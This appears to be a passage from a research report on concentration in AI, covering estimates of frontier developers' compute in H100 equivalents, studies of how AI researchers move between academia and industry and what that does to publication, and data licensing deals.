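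Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix that Nvidia sold outside China, after an installation delay of half a quarter to two quarters. By this estimate, OpenAI had 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023, 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. Its power capacity roughly tripled each year, but its compute roughly quadrupled because newer chips do more computation per watt.

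OpenAI's power figures may cover the computing equipment alone or whole sites, including cooling. Epoch AI considers the first reading 90 percent likely. If the figures cover whole sites, OpenAI would have had only a little over a million H100e at the end of 2025. Its spending supports the higher estimate, which assumes they cover equipment alone. OpenAI reportedly paid $16.3 billion for cloud compute in 2025, which at the rental prices of the time implies about 1.64 million H100e at the end of the year. The two methods agree less well for 2024, when the estimate based on spending is about a third higher than the one based on power.

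### What five developers used in December 2025

The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025. They cover research, training and inference.

| Developer | Median (H100e) | 90 percent interval (H100e) | Share of the five (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 26 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19 |
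| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10 |

Epoch AI (2026) believes that no other developers had more compute than these five, but says it knows the American industry best.

SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because most of its chips are in two data centres near Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, which its parent company SpaceX describes in public filings. Even so, a newer run of Epoch AI's model gives 635,000 H100e instead of 615,000.

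The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. The main figure, 1.4 GW, comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its own investors, and OpenAI had an obvious reason to make a competitor look small. The figure would put Anthropic at about three-quarters of OpenAI's power, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 percent as much on cloud compute in 2025. This may be because much of its capacity arrived late in the year, or because its Amazon and Google chips were cheaper. An Indiana campus that Amazon built for Anthropic provides some independent support. It held about 470,000 H100e, and Anthropic rented many other chips elsewhere, so a total above one million H100e is plausible.

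Google DeepMind's share of Google's chips is harder to estimate than the total number of chips. Google owned about 4.98 million H100e, of which Epoch AI assumes that 69 percent, or 3.42 million, was already running. Google's finance chief said that around half of the company's machine-learning compute served its cloud business in 2025. Epoch AI guesses that Google DeepMind's models used 35 percent of the cloud half, mainly for business customers, and 57 percent of the other half, for research and consumer products. This averages to 46 percent, or 1.58 million H100e, but the share could easily be a third or two-thirds. The research firm SemiAnalysis put Google DeepMind's training alone at about 40 percent of all Google's compute, which would leave little for consumer chatbots, advertising and everything else outside the cloud half.

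Meta uses a lot of its compute to choose the posts and advertisements shown on its social networks. Epoch AI estimates that between 33 and 80 percent of Meta's running compute went to its AI laboratory. The estimate is based partly on an offhand remark on a podcast, and Epoch AI calls the range "pretty rough".

Given these intervals, OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind is slight. The two estimates rest mostly on separate evidence, so the overlap between their intervals makes the ranking doubtful. Epoch AI points out that overlap matters less when two companies' figures depend on the same uncertain total, because they then rise or fall together. If the errors are independent and each estimate follows a lognormal curve (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), there is about a 40 percent chance that Google DeepMind had more.

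The order may also differ for compute used to build new models. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve users, leaving around 900,000 H100e for research and training. Epoch AI finds it quite plausible that Google DeepMind had more than that. Anthropic spent most of its compute budget on research and training, so its compute for those purposes was probably closer to OpenAI's than the table suggests. Testing whether the developers with the most training compute have the best models would require these figures, which are even less certain than the totals.

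### The five developers' share of the world total

The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e. Epoch AI estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, but some of those chips were still in warehouses, in transit or waiting for installation. About 16 million H100e were running if chips go into use one quarter after their sale, or about 12 million if they take two quarters.

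| World total | H100e | Share of the five developers (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| All chips sold | 20 million | 31 |
| Chips running, with a delay of one quarter | 16 million | 38 |
| Chips running, with a delay of two quarters | 12 million | 51 |

The 31 percent is too low as a share of working compute, since the developers' figures leave out chips that were not yet running. The 51 percent is probably too high, because a longer delay would also reduce the number of working chips at Google and Meta. Using Epoch AI's low-end figures for those two companies lowers the five developers' total to about 5.6 million H100e, or 47 percent of 12 million. The industry's delays are poorly documented. CoreWeave once reported about three months between delivery and first revenue and later cut this to weeks, while overheating delayed many installations of Nvidia's GB200 for months in early 2025.

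Adding medians gives only an approximate total, because the median of a sum need not equal the sum of the medians. For example, Epoch AI's median estimates for Meta's laboratory are 892,000 H100e of Meta's own chips and 91,000 H100e of rented ones. These add up to 983,000, but the median for the two together is 996,000. Adding the ends of the five intervals would be worse, since it would assume that all five estimates are too high or too low at once.

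The total also excludes the machines on which Microsoft ran OpenAI's models for its own customers. These may have equaled up to a quarter of OpenAI's compute, which would add almost three percentage points to the 38 percent.

If the five developers are treated as the only users of AI compute, the HHI is about 2,200, well into the "highly concentrated" band. As shares of the world's 16 million H100e, their use ranges from about 4 to 11 percent each and contributes about 325 points to the index. If nobody else used more than 6 percent of the world's compute, the full index would be below 700. Ownership is therefore more concentrated than use when both are measured against all AI compute, and the index for use is high only when frontier developers alone are counted.

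About 10 million working H100e were outside the five laboratories if the delay was one quarter. Epoch AI estimates that a developer with one million H100e could run dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once, so the world had enough hardware for more frontier developers. But most of the hardware outside the five laboratories was in use for other purposes. Smaller developers and people running open-weight models used some of it, and the rest went to recommendation systems, image and video generation, biology and robotics. A newcomer would have to outbid these users for chips, and would still need the staff and the data.

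### Peak speed and useful work

Two chips with the same H100e rating can differ in memory, networking and software. Some chips also sit idle. Epoch AI counts the capacity available to a developer, whether or not the developer uses it.

*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) reports that peak compute grew 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold. A developer with the newest chips may therefore have a larger share of the world's useful capacity than of its H100e, at least for running agents.

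H100e figures probably overstate how much work Chinese chips can do in practice. Epoch AI describes the chips' software as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training when they can get them. A Chinese developer may therefore get less work from a given number of H100e than an American one.

### What faster growth would do to the shares

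OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's roughly tripled in 2025. Epoch AI illustrates what such a difference could do. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20 percent of the world's compute, theirs quadruples every year and the world total triples. Their share then grows by a factor of 4/3 a year, and after t years it is

20 percent × (4/3)^t

It doubles to 40 percent after about 2.4 years and reaches 84 percent after five.

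The formula isn't a forecast, because after 5.6 years it gives the two developers all the compute in the world, and later more than all of it. Long before then, they would be competing for nearly every new chip, and their growth would have to slow to the rate at which chip production grows, unless production sped up. Epoch AI estimates that sustaining fourfold growth at that stage would require the industry to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically accelerates economic growth.

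The result is also very sensitive to the world's growth rate. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that world capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, the two developers' share takes 3.6 years to double. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, finds that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world's total stock grew at that rate, the share would double in about a year and a half. The result also depends on the estimate of fourfold growth for OpenAI, which is based on just two annual increases.

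### Developments in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic are still rapidly increasing their spending on compute. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times its 2025 spending. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. He estimates OpenAI's growth at threefold a year.

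However, spending can grow faster than compute. By May 2026, the hourly price of renting chips had risen about 30 percent since the start of the year, and Epoch AI named OpenAI and Anthropic that month as the most likely causes of the shortage. If both developers still quadruple their compute in 2026 while the world total triples, their combined share of working chips will rise from about 18 percent to about 24 percent. Epoch AI has not made a formal forecast for the end of the year.

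In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, Hutcheson (2026) argues from Anthropic's construction plans that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to frontier compute growth. The supply of chips and electricity could still limit that growth.

SpaceX now also rents compute to its competitors. In May it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. By mid-2026 its two campuses had about 1.4 million H100e, of which about 1.1 million remained for SpaceXAI. Google then agreed to rent another 110,000 chips from SpaceX, probably about 280,000 H100e, starting in October. The December 2025 table is therefore a poor guide to who used which compute a year later.

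The company with the largest single data centre has also changed often. Epoch AI finds that the compute at the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and data centres associated with Anthropic and Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceXAI have each been the largest at some point.

### China's share

Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about a million H100e. This share had fallen over time and was smaller than that of any of the largest American hyperscalers. The figure covers only official purchases, but Epoch AI estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e of Nvidia chips also reached China in 2024 and 2025 in violation of American export controls. Nvidia's sales already include these chips, so counting them as Chinese raises China's share to roughly 6.5 to 13 percent without changing the world total. At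 the upper end of that range, Chinese companies together owned more than Meta.

Ownership figures exclude the chips that Chinese developers rent abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade-press account of a South China Morning Post article, puts this rented capacity at about 1 million H100e in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure equals all the compute that Chinese companies officially owned at the end of 2025. The 2027 figure may already be out of date because, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI*, Washington and American laboratories moved in November to block smuggled chips, offshore rental and the use of American models' outputs for training.

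China's domestic chip production is unlikely to close the gap soon. Huawei makes fewer and slower chips than Nvidia, and *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that it will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia. High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, is a major constraint. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's usable domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

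American export policy could change China's share much faster. The Council on Foreign Relations considers a case in which the United States lets China buy three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026. An H200 counts as one H100e, so the purchase would add three times the compute that Chinese companies officially owned at the end of 2025. It would also add more than the Council expects China to produce for itself until 2028 or 2029.

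*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the computing capacity of a single site, Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which is one of China's largest AI data centres. Cottier and Bye used satellite images to identify the type, size and number of cooling units on the roofs. From these they worked out how much heat each building could shed, and so how much power its computers could draw. Blurred fan blades and water vapour showed which buildings were running. They then used Huawei's sales to estimate that the site held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. Counting each 910C as about 0.76 H100e, they estimated that the site had 81,000 H100e in November 2026, with a 90 percent interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

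Colossus 2 had about 14 times as much compute as Horinger, so Horinger's capacity was about 7 percent of Colossus 2's (3 to 12 percent given the interval). The five American hyperscalers also owned about 14 times as much compute as Chinese companies at the end of 2025, but the match is partly a coincidence. Horinger had taken only about 11 percent of the 910C chips available by August, and two other Chinese sites may be slightly larger. Comparing Horinger with Colossus 2 gives better evidence of how much compute China has in one place than of how much it has in total.

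Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the campus will grow to 141,000 H100e by early 2028. Colossus 2 should have about 1.8 million a year earlier.

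## Employment and publication records on AI researchers

Discussions of AI talent often conflate three kinds of move: from universities to industry, from other companies to a few leading developers, and between those developers. Suppose a professor joins a bank's AI team, then Google, then Anthropic. Only the move from the bank to Google increases the leading developers' combined share of researchers, because the bank is not a leading developer and Google and Anthropic both are. Many researchers go straight from a university to a leading developer, which also increases that share, but a count of all departures to industry doesn't distinguish them from researchers who join other companies.

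### From universities to industry

Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, used US Census Bureau job records to follow 42,000 AI researchers in the United States between 2001 and 2021. These records come from state unemployment insurance and cover more than 95 percent of private-sector employment. Earlier studies mostly relied on surveys or on the employers named on published papers, which don't show where researchers work after they stop publishing.

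A paper gives an author's name and institution but no date of birth or home address, so the team had to link papers to job records indirectly. For each author, they searched for people of that name living within 50 miles of the institution, found the institution in the Census Bureau's register of businesses, and kept the person who had held a job there within two years of the paper's publication. This matched 63 percent of all paper-author pairs. A person counted as an AI researcher if the field they published in most was one of seven, such as machine learning or computer vision.

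By this count, 48 percent of AI researchers worked in industry in 2001 and 68 percent in 2019. "Industry" covers every employer outside higher education, including hospitals as well as companies like Google. One AI paper is enough to count as a researcher, so the 68 percent includes somebody who wrote one as a student and now maintains software for an insurer.

The number of AI researchers in academia roughly tripled over the two decades, from about 3,800 to 12,000, while the number in industry grew more than sixfold, from 3,500 to 22,500. In 2021, 3.4 percent of academic AI researchers left for industry, up from 2.2 percent about a decade earlier. Most of those who left were under 40.

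A different set of records also shows a shift away from academia. In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) matched authors from 89 computer-science conferences with job histories posted on a professional networking site, covering about 150,000 researchers worldwide. Three years after finishing their PhDs, 61 percent of the 2005 graduates worked in academia, compared with 47 percent of the 2020 graduates.

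Newer figures suggest a shift toward academia instead. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly collection of AI statistics, reports that American and Canadian universities produced 22 percent more AI PhDs in 2024 than in 2022, and that the whole increase went into academic jobs. Stanford HAI's web summary says the share going to industry "has stayed flat", but *AI in Academia*, Wally Boston's blog post about the report, gives that share as 77 percent in 2022 and 62.75 percent in 2024. It was probably the *number* going to industry that stayed flat, since the same number out of a total 22 percent larger would be 77/1.22, or 63 percent. Two years is a short period, and someone who took a university post in 2024 may have joined a company since.

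### What researchers earn

Pay is the obvious reason for AI researchers to leave universities. In Akcigit and colleagues' data, an AI researcher at the threshold of the top 1 percent in industry earned $595,000 in 2001 and $1.94 million in 2021, in 2015 dollars. The academic threshold rose only from $301,000 to $392,000. The gap grew about fivefold, to roughly $1.5 million a year, compared with 75 percent growth among scientists of all kinds.

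These figures omit unexercised stock options and capital gains, so they exclude much of what an early employee of a successful start-up can make. They also provide little information about ordinary researchers. From 2011 to 2021, men doing AI research in industry earned about $158,000 on average and women about $113,000. Average academic pay fell by 22 percent in real terms over the two decades, but probably in part because the data included a growing number of PhD students and part-time teachers. The pay of researchers who left academia is a better guide to the typical researcher's choice. Three years after moving to industry, they earned 63 percent more relative to similar researchers who had switched universities.

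Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that leading researchers care about computing power, influence over what the company builds and the freedom to follow their own technical approach, as well as pay. Some want to earn as much as they can now, because they expect AI to take over part of their work and weaken their bargaining position.

### From industry at large to a few firms

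There is less evidence that researchers are gathering in a few firms than that they are leaving universities. Akcigit and colleagues define "incumbents" as firms that are at least 20 years old and have at least 1,000 employees. Before 2017, about 2.6 percent of young academic AI researchers moved to incumbents each year. That share later rose to 3.8 percent, while the share moving to other firms stayed at 2.6 percent.

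The 20-year cut-off suits AI companies poorly. Google turned 20 in 2018, so researchers who joined it may have started to count as joining an old firm at about the time the rise appears. Facebook, now Meta, was still under 20 when the data ended. Some of the rise may therefore come from the definition. Even at the end of the data, about 40 percent of the young leavers were going to younger or smaller firms.

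The six firms that Miserocchi and colleagues name are Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta and Microsoft. Between the PhD graduates of 2005 and those of 2020, the share working for one of these firms three years after graduation rose from about 5 to 11 percent. The share in tenure-track university posts fell from 26 to 15 percent, while the share in industry as a whole rose from 39 to 53 percent. The six firms' share of the PhDs in industry therefore rose from about 13 percent to about 21 percent, so employment did become more concentrated. But companies outside the six accounted for 8 of the 14 percentage points that industry gained.

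People with more AI papers were more likely to join the six. This might mean that the six got the best researchers, or only that people who want such jobs write AI papers. To separate these explanations, Miserocchi and colleagues looked at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference that publishes referees' reports on both rejected and accepted papers.

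Three or four referees score each ICLR submission from 1 to 10, and a 6 means marginal acceptance. Editors accept most papers that average above 6.5 and reject most below 5. Between those scores, the decision depends heavily on which editor handles the paper, so two authors of similar ability can get opposite results. Miserocchi and colleagues studied people who first submitted between 2017 and 2020 and did not already work for one of the six firms.

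The most common referee score on a paper averaged 6.3 for accepted authors and 4.0 for rejected authors, so the study could not compare the two groups directly. Instead, it gave more weight to rejected authors who resembled the accepted ones, until the two groups had the same averages for referee scores, age, education, past publications and past jobs. It then compared how many people in each group moved to one of the six firms before and after the decision.

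Acceptance raised the chance of working for one of the six by 2.9 percentage points a year later and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the two years after that. For students and postdoctoral researchers, the effect reached 9.4 points by the third year, and it came almost entirely from men. Women in this group were instead more likely to get a tenure-track post.

The matching was imperfect, since accepted papers still had an average score 0.38 points higher after the weighting. Editors may also recognise good papers that referees underrate. Either problem would make acceptance look more valuable than it is. The result is still good evidence that the big firms recruit on demonstrated research ability, but the comparison doesn't measure what share of the ablest researchers they end up with.

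*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest study of hiring across industry. The researchers searched about 535 million employment records for job titles and descriptions containing any of 213 AI-related terms, then traced where people in those jobs went next, from 2010 to 2022. Among firms that hired at least one such person in a given year, the 10 percent that hired the most made 55.8 percent of these hires in 2010 and 73 percent in 2022.

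The top tenth of firms, whose share of AI hiring rose, is a much larger group than the few developers people worry about. The American network alone had 2,255 companies in 2022, so its top tenth would be over 200 companies, and its ten most central included JPMorgan Chase, Walmart and General Motors. Hiring for other jobs was more concentrated throughout, with the top tenth making about 83 percent of hires. Some of the increase in AI hiring may also come from sparse early data, since no firm can be far ahead when most have only one or two recorded hires.

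Li and colleagues also estimated how strongly past hiring attracts new hires. In the United States, the number of new AI hires a firm attracts rises slightly more than in proportion to its past AI hires, with an exponent of 1.046. A firm with ten times as many past AI hires attracts about 11 times as many new ones (10^1.046), compared with about 9 times for other kinds of worker.

Their data cover only moves between publicly listed firms. This excludes the companies that matter most at the frontier, OpenAI and Anthropic in those years, as well as everyone who came directly from a university.

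### Movement among the leading developers

The most useful data on the boom itself come from Zeki, a British data company that tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies, using public information from August 2026. Nolan (2026) published the results in the Fortune article *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*.

| Company | Hires per departure | Average yearly staff growth since 2022 (percent) |
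|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27 |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | not reported |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 97 |
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152 |

DeepMind still hires about two people for each one it loses, down from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023.

The ratio of hires to departures is a poor measure of loyalty because it depends heavily on growth. If two companies each have 100 researchers and lose 10 in a year, one that wants to grow by 20 percent has to hire 30 people, a ratio of 3, while one that wants to grow by 150 percent has to hire 160, a ratio of 16, even though researchers are equally likely to quit either company. The growth rates should also be compared carefully, since OpenAI and Anthropic started from a much smaller base.

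Of the people who left DeepMind in the year before Zeki's count, 60 percent went to three other leading developers: 25 percent to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. Nolan doesn't say how many of the rest founded companies, joined smaller ones or returned to universities.

In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, DeepMind's share of these hires fell from 49 percent in 2022–23 to 18.6 percent in 2025–26. Anthropic and the French developer Mistral gained the most, so part of the share DeepMind lost went to a developer outside the leading American group.

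Employers try to slow these moves. Fortune (2025) reported that DeepMind was enforcing clauses that barred some researchers from joining a rival for six to twelve months. If a method becomes outdated within a year, such a delay protects much of its value, even though the researcher eventually leaves.

Recruitment from outside the group is harder to see in these figures. Axios reports that more than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI, but that number isn't limited to researchers.

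### Whether turnover and start-ups count against concentration

If five developers employ most of the best researchers, their combined share stays the same even when researchers move among the five every year. This turnover does make it harder for any one of the five to stay ahead, because researchers take what they know to their next employer. It therefore eases concern about a single dominant developer more than concern about a small dominant group.

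Li and colleagues found a lot of turnover among firms as well as workers. They defined the core of the hiring network as the top tenth of firms by centrality, where a firm is central if it recruits from other central firms. On average, 72.6 percent of firms in the American AI core stayed in it from one year to the next, compared with 90.5 percent in the core for other jobs. They took this to mean that outsiders can still break in. That is plausible, but the AI network is also smaller, so a few hires can move a firm into or out of the core.

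Start-ups are a better test because they increase the number of AI developers. The strongest example is Anthropic, which was founded by former OpenAI employees and is now the main destination for people leaving DeepMind. Researchers are still leaving large developers to found companies. Nolan reports that Jeff Dean, Google's long-time chief scientist, left in August 2026 with three senior colleagues to start Discovery Loop. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on game-playing systems such as AlphaGo, founded Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. Two other DeepMind researchers founded Reflection AI in 2024.

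A start-up reduces concentration only if it keeps its staff and can afford to compete. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, lost four co-founders within a year, and one of them, Lilian Weng, reportedly returned to OpenAI. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, lost its chief executive to Meta. Large firms can also take a start-up's key staff through licence-and-hire deals. A start-up with $1.1 billion, a large sum for a new company, would still have less than Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX for one month of computing.

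A new company can get around the cost of compute by finding a method that needs less of it, but founders from the same few laboratories may be badly placed to find one. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes frontier AI as deeply insular, with a shared intellectual tradition that narrows the range of designs people try. It describes AMI Labs, founded by Meta's former AI research head Yann LeCun, as perhaps the most significant attempt to bring in a different tradition, because LeCun rejects the usual approach of scaling up language-model designs. On this view, ten start-ups founded by former DeepMind staff would add less diversity than their number suggests. The argument is reasonable, but so far it is based on the founders' backgrounds, without any comparison of what they build.

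### What moves do to open publication

Researchers publish much less once they join a company. Akcigit and colleagues compared people who left academia for industry with people of the same age and field who changed universities in the same year. This is fairer than a comparison with people who did not move, since both groups had chosen to move. Relative to the comparison group, those in industry wrote 65 percent fewer papers a year and received 530 percent more patents three years after the move.

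The 530 percent increase in patents is less dramatic than it looks because it starts from a low base. Before moving, these researchers averaged 0.06 patents a year, or about one every 17 years. The increase brings that to 0.38, or roughly two every five years, while their papers drop from about 2.1 a year to 0.7. The patent estimate is also very uncertain. Its standard error implies a 95 percent interval from about 120 to 1,700 percent, while the interval for papers is much narrower, from a 57 to a 71 percent decline.

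Miserocchi and colleagues found a similar drop when they compared people who first moved to one of the six big firms with people who first moved to a tenure-track job. Five years later, the first group published 46 percent fewer AI papers and 65 percent fewer papers in other areas of computer science. They estimate that about 1,050 AI papers and nearly 2,000 others never reach the public each year as a result.

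They treat the estimate with caution. Researchers who hope for a job at a big firm may publish unusually much just before they get it, which would make the later fall look too large. If they would have kept publishing more and more in academia, the true loss is bigger than the estimate. Universities also might not have had a tenure-track job for each of these people.

A thousand papers is also a small part of the total. Stanford HAI counted about 62,000 AI conference papers in 2024, though by a looser definition. The kind of paper lost matters more than the number. After joining a big firm, researchers became relatively more likely to write a highly cited AI paper and less likely to write one in other areas. Public work fell noticeably in security, robotics and software engineering. Outsiders need security research to find weaknesses in AI systems and software engineering research to test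 AI-written code, so these losses directly affect outside scrutiny.

Companies' presence in the open literature has since shrunk. By Stanford HAI's count, industry produced 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2022 but only six of those of 2024, even though it built over 90 percent of notable AI models in 2025. The count of six excludes papers written jointly with universities; when these are included, Google's name was on seven of the top 100. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) finds that the share of papers with an industry author at five AI conferences has also fallen since a peak between 2018 and 2021. Either companies withholding research or academics publishing more could explain this pattern.

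There is direct evidence that DeepMind withholds some research. Nolan cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that it had introduced stricter internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. Zeki's researchers think the tighter rules may have made DeepMind less attractive to people who care about publishing. If so, secrecy makes recruitment harder, which gives companies some reason to stay open.

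### The missing count of top researchers

None of these records shows what share of the world's top AI researchers the leading developers employ. Akcigit and colleagues' data end in 2021, Li and colleagues' in 2022 and Miserocchi and colleagues' in 2023, so they cover little or none of the boom that followed ChatGPT. The six firms in Miserocchi and colleagues' data include IBM but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Zeki's figures are recent, but there is no count of comparable researchers everywhere else, so it's unclear whether the 20,900 people at its ten companies are most of the field's top researchers or a modest fraction of them.

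Epoch AI collects company headcounts but warns that they are not directly comparable. OpenAI's total includes many support staff whose counterparts at Google work outside DeepMind, and companies also differ in how much work they contract out.

A direct measurement would involve listing leading researchers and finding out where each of them works now. Older landmark papers would be a better source for the list than recent papers, because researchers who join companies publish less. Zeki has done this for the paper on AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, and found that 13 of the paper's 29 named authors have since left DeepMind. Nobody appears to have done the same for a few hundred such papers and all the leading developers.

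## Contracts and platform records on training data

Many developers can train models on the same newspaper archive, whereas a chip runs in one data centre and a researcher usually works for one employer. Developers' shares of all data could therefore add up to far more than 100 percent, so a concentration ratio would mean little. It is more useful to ask whether a competitor can get the same material, or something as good, at a price it can afford.

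*Layered Data, Layered Power* (Radsch, 2026) sorts data into four types. Radsch works at the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. The paper offers a framework with examples but doesn't measure how much any type of data improves a model.

| Type of data | Who can get it | Main costs | Does one firm's use shut others out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's own user data | The company that runs the service | Little, once the service has users | Yes, unless the company sells access |
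| Licensed data | Anyone to whom the owner will sell | From a few cents per image to about $60 million a year for a large website | Only under an exclusive contract |
| Public web data | Anyone with a crawler (a program that copies web pages), unless the site blocks it | Collection, cleaning and lawsuits | No, but blocking favours firms that already have copies |
| Synthetic data | Anyone with a good enough model and the chips to run it | Compute, and staff to filter the results | No |

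### User data and the public web

Technology companies collect user data as a by-product of their services. Meta trained models on public Facebook and Instagram posts, Microsoft used content from LinkedIn and Bing, and X shared its users' data with xAI. According to Radsch, most such companies changed their terms of service to permit training without explicitly notifying users. Some let users opt out, but they usually include users' data by default.

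Competitors can't easily copy this material. People upload more than 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, and Google, which owns YouTube, has told other companies that training on it violates the site's terms. AI companies have paid independent creators roughly $1 to $4 per minute for unpublished footage. At those prices, one day of YouTube uploads would cost between $43 million and $173 million. Most uploads are probably worth less than footage a buyer has chosen, so the true value is lower, but no start-up could buy a collection like Google's.

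The public web is more open, though less so than it was. Cloudflare, a company that handles about 20 percent of web traffic, now blocks AI crawlers by default. Developers that copied those sites earlier still have their copies, while newcomers have to ask permission or pay. Google also has an advantage over start-ups, because website owners fear losing their place in its search results if they refuse its AI products.

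### What buyers paid, and to whom

Two groups of researchers have compiled lists of data deals from public sources. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) lists 73 deals from 2016 to 2025. OpenAI is the buyer in 24 and Google in six. Only 16 deals have a public price, and these prices total $677.3 million, using the low end of each range.

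Four of the 73 entries are lawsuits, including two of OpenAI's 24, and several others are unconfirmed. The $677.3 million total adds five years of payments from OpenAI to News Corp, which owns the *Wall Street Journal*, to one year of payments from Google to the discussion site Reddit. Jia and colleagues warn that their list misses private deals and overrepresents large American and English-language ones.

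Their table can nevertheless be used to calculate a rough HHI for buyers, based on the number of deals. If each undisclosed buyer is a different company, the index is about 1,270, which is within the range calculated above for chip ownership. The similarity is misleading because OpenAI's purchase of an article doesn't use it up, whereas nobody else can use a chip in Google's data centre without Google's consent.

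*The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) lists 24 arrangements, most with prices. Some aren't licences, including a legal settlement, a free dataset and Meta's $14.3 billion purchase of 49 percent of the data-labelling company Scale AI. The two lists sometimes differ. The academic publisher Wiley's deals are worth $44 million in one and $23 million in the other, perhaps because the figures cover different periods.

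Prices vary with the material. Freepik sold about 200 million images for around $6 million, or about 3 cents each. HarperCollins got $5,000 per book and split it equally with the author. The *New York Times* gets $20 million to $25 million a year from Amazon.

The money mostly goes to whoever controls a large collection. Only six of the 73 deals mention sharing revenue with the people who made the material. Reddit had earned $203 million from data licences by early 2024 and paid nothing to the volunteers who wrote its posts. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas count seven arrangements out of 24 that pay the original creators. Their table has a plain "no" for only nine of the other 17 and lists most of the rest as unclear, partial or not applicable, so their conclusion that all 17 reward only intermediaries goes too far.

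Developers also pay people to create new data. Mercor, which hires experts to write training material for several AI laboratories, had annualised revenue of about $450 million in 2025. That is two-thirds of the combined value of the priced deals in Jia and colleagues' list, some of which cover several years. A rich developer may gain a larger advantage from expert material written to its specification than from an archive that competitors can also license.

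Rob Kelly, who has logged 99 AI licensing deals, finds that newer deals focus less on training, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). Buyers increasingly want permission to fetch current articles and show or summarise them when a user asks a question. Such a deal can make a chatbot more useful without making the underlying model more capable.

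### Which deals are exclusive

Radsch reviewed the public information on licensing deals and found exclusivity "extraordinarily rare". The best-known sellers have mostly found several buyers.

| Seller | Buyers | Reported price |
|---|---|---|
| Associated Press | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Apple | Undisclosed |
| News Corp | OpenAI, Meta | OpenAI: more than $250 million over five years; Meta: up to $50 million a year for three years |
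| Condé Nast | OpenAI, Meta | Undisclosed |
| Reddit | Google, OpenAI | About $60 million each |
| Shutterstock | Amazon, Apple, Google, OpenAI and others | $25–50 million each |
| *New York Times* | Amazon | $20–25 million a year |

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas classify News Corp's 2024 deal with OpenAI as exclusive, the only licence on their list described this way, and say that exclusivity raises the price. But TheWrap's *News Corp, Meta Strike AI Content Licensing Deal* reports a deal that lets Meta train its models on News Corp's American and British content. Meta signed in March 2026, less than two years into OpenAI's five-year term, so OpenAI's deal either wasn't exclusive or was exclusive in a narrower sense that allowed Meta's. Meta pays up to $50 million a year, a figure Tobitt (2026) also reports in *Who's suing AI and who's signing*, and OpenAI pays about the same on average.

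Condé Nast, which publishes *Vogue* and the *New Yorker*, made a deal with OpenAI in 2024 and now has a licensing deal with Meta as well, according to *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026). The Associated Press added two buyers, Anthropic and Apple, within about a month. The Anthropic agreement lets the Claude chatbot show election results, and *AP news is now available through Siri AI* (Associated Press, 2026) announces the agreement with Apple. Apple has offered partnerships to more than 20 news organisations, according to *Apple strikes AI deals with national, international and local news publishers* (Editor and Publisher).

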